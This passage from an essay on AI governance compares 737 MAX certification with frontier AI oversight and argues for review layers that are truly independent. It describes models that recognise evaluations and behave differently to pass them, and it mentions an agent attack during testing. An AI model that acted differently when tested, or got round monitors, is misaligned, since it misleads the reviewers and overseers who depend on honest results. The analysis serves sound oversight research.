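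The FAA is now delegating more to Boeing again after a period of tighter control. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from signing the final airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX planes. It renewed Boeing's broader delegated authority for three years from June 2025, and that September it let Boeing sign some of the certificates again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. The certificates concern whether workers built each plane correctly, whereas the MCAS failure was in the design. Still, alternating is sensible because the FAA can compare the defects each group finds in planes from the same factory.

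Two of the 14 recommendations the inspector general's office made in 2021 were still open in June 2026. One would update the rule for certifying changes to an older design so that it properly addresses new technology. The other would require the FAA's pilot-training specialists to document their approvals and tests. Both concern weaknesses that helped MCAS get through certification.

### Shared evidence in AI governance

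Much AI oversight also starts from the developer's documents. The developer writes a threat model, a list of the ways its AI could cause serious harm. It designs tests for those harms, runs them and writes a report. The Illinois auditors, the state's attorney general and the Accord's board committee will all rely largely on those documents or on reports about them.

Each of these layers can work properly and still miss a danger that the threat model leaves out. For instance, if the threat model is based on the assumption that danger begins at release, every check comes too late for an attack during testing, such as the one by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

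Agreement between a developer and its reviewer can also look like stronger evidence than it is. METR calculated its figure of 1.97 for the speed-up in Anthropic's research from Anthropic's own report, so it doesn't independently confirm the company's estimate of just under 2. Reading a company's evidence critically is still useful, as METR's criticism of the February risk report shows, but a reviewer who relies on that evidence can find a bad argument much more easily than a wrong or missing number.

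Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of validating the ones a company has picked. They also propose that each audit finding list the assumptions it depends on and expire automatically when any of them stops being true. Under that rule, Boeing's rating of MCAS would have lapsed in 2016, when the system became four times as strong.

A model that behaves differently under test is an especially serious shared cause, because it can mislead honest, well-paid reviewers who have never spoken to each other. In the earlier example, half of unsafe models recognise the test. Those models pass 95% of the time, while the rest pass 10% of the time. If four reviewers each run that test, about 41% of unsafe models will pass all four. If no model recognised the test, only 0.01% would. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming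 harder to oversee.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure can't solve this problem. A court can order a company to reveal how a simple secret program works, but Rost thinks even full access to a model and its training logs isn't enough if the model adjusts its behaviour when it detects an evaluation. That may be too pessimistic, since researchers have had some success at detecting deception from a model's internal activity. Rost compared only six arrangements and rated them all himself, and he offers his conclusions as hypotheses. He also points out that the most capable systems in his comparison have the weakest institutions, so it can't show whether capability or weak institutions cause the problem.

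OpenAI's use of four outside assessors is a modest example of making layers differ. If a model passes a behavioural test it should fail, Goodfire might catch the problem by looking inside the model, and Transluce, which checks OpenAI's own tests, might notice that the test is easy to game. But OpenAI chose all four assessors and set the terms of their access, so they may share any blind spots those terms create.

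### How to tell whether layers are independent

Two layers can share a mistake because they use the same data or method, or because the people running them want the same answer. Giving each layer its own data, methods and source of pay addresses these causes. The layers also need separate authority to stop a release, because detecting a fault doesn't help if nobody acts on it. If the only person who can stop a release ignores one valid warning in five, at least 20% of the dangerous models that reviewers catch will be released, however many reviewers there are. Naming an owner for each judgement reduces the shirking that Sagan describes, since nobody can assume that someone else made the decision.

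| Test | 737 MAX | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate data:** can this layer get evidence that the company did not prepare? | FAA engineers worked mainly from Boeing's documents | METR's team inside Anthropic can look for its own; most outside evaluators can't |
| **Separate methods:** would something that fools another layer's test fool this one too? | Several layers assumed that pilots would react quickly | Most evaluators watch how a model behaves; a few look inside it |
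| **Separate pay:** who can cut this reviewer's income? | Boeing paid the people who approved its work for the FAA | Developers will pay the Accord's auditors; METR takes no payment from them |
| **Separate authority:** can this layer stop a release if the others object? | Foreign regulators could, and grounded the MAX before the FAA did | The European Commission can restrict a model in the EU; outside evaluators can only publish, and some need permission |
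| **Named owner:** who made this judgement, and did that person understand it? | Boeing's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it, according to the House committee | Anthropic has an officer in charge of its policy; the Accord names no one |

A layer can be useful without passing every test. An internal team will never have separate pay, but it sees problems that outsiders can't. The tests matter more for the stack as a whole. For each important judgement, at least one layer should have its own evidence and at least one should be able to stop the release.

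Some separation takes very little extra work. Mechanics once left the same seals out of all three engines of a Lockheed L-1011, and all three leaked oil. Downer reports that airlines flying twin-engined planes across oceans must now have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine, which doesn't require an extra engine or inspection. An AI developer could likewise ask one group to write the threat model and another, which hasn't read it, to write its own list of dangers. The developer should then look more closely at any danger that appears on only one list.

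Developers and regulators could also estimate β by planting faults. Suppose they hide 100 known faults in test models and company records, and the internal team and the auditor each miss 20. If the two layers were independent, they would both miss about four of the same faults. If they both miss the same 12, the formula puts β at about 56%, so more than half of each layer's misses come from a cause they share. Developers and regulators could look for that cause by examining those 12 faults. People can only plant faults they have thought of, so the real β could be higher.
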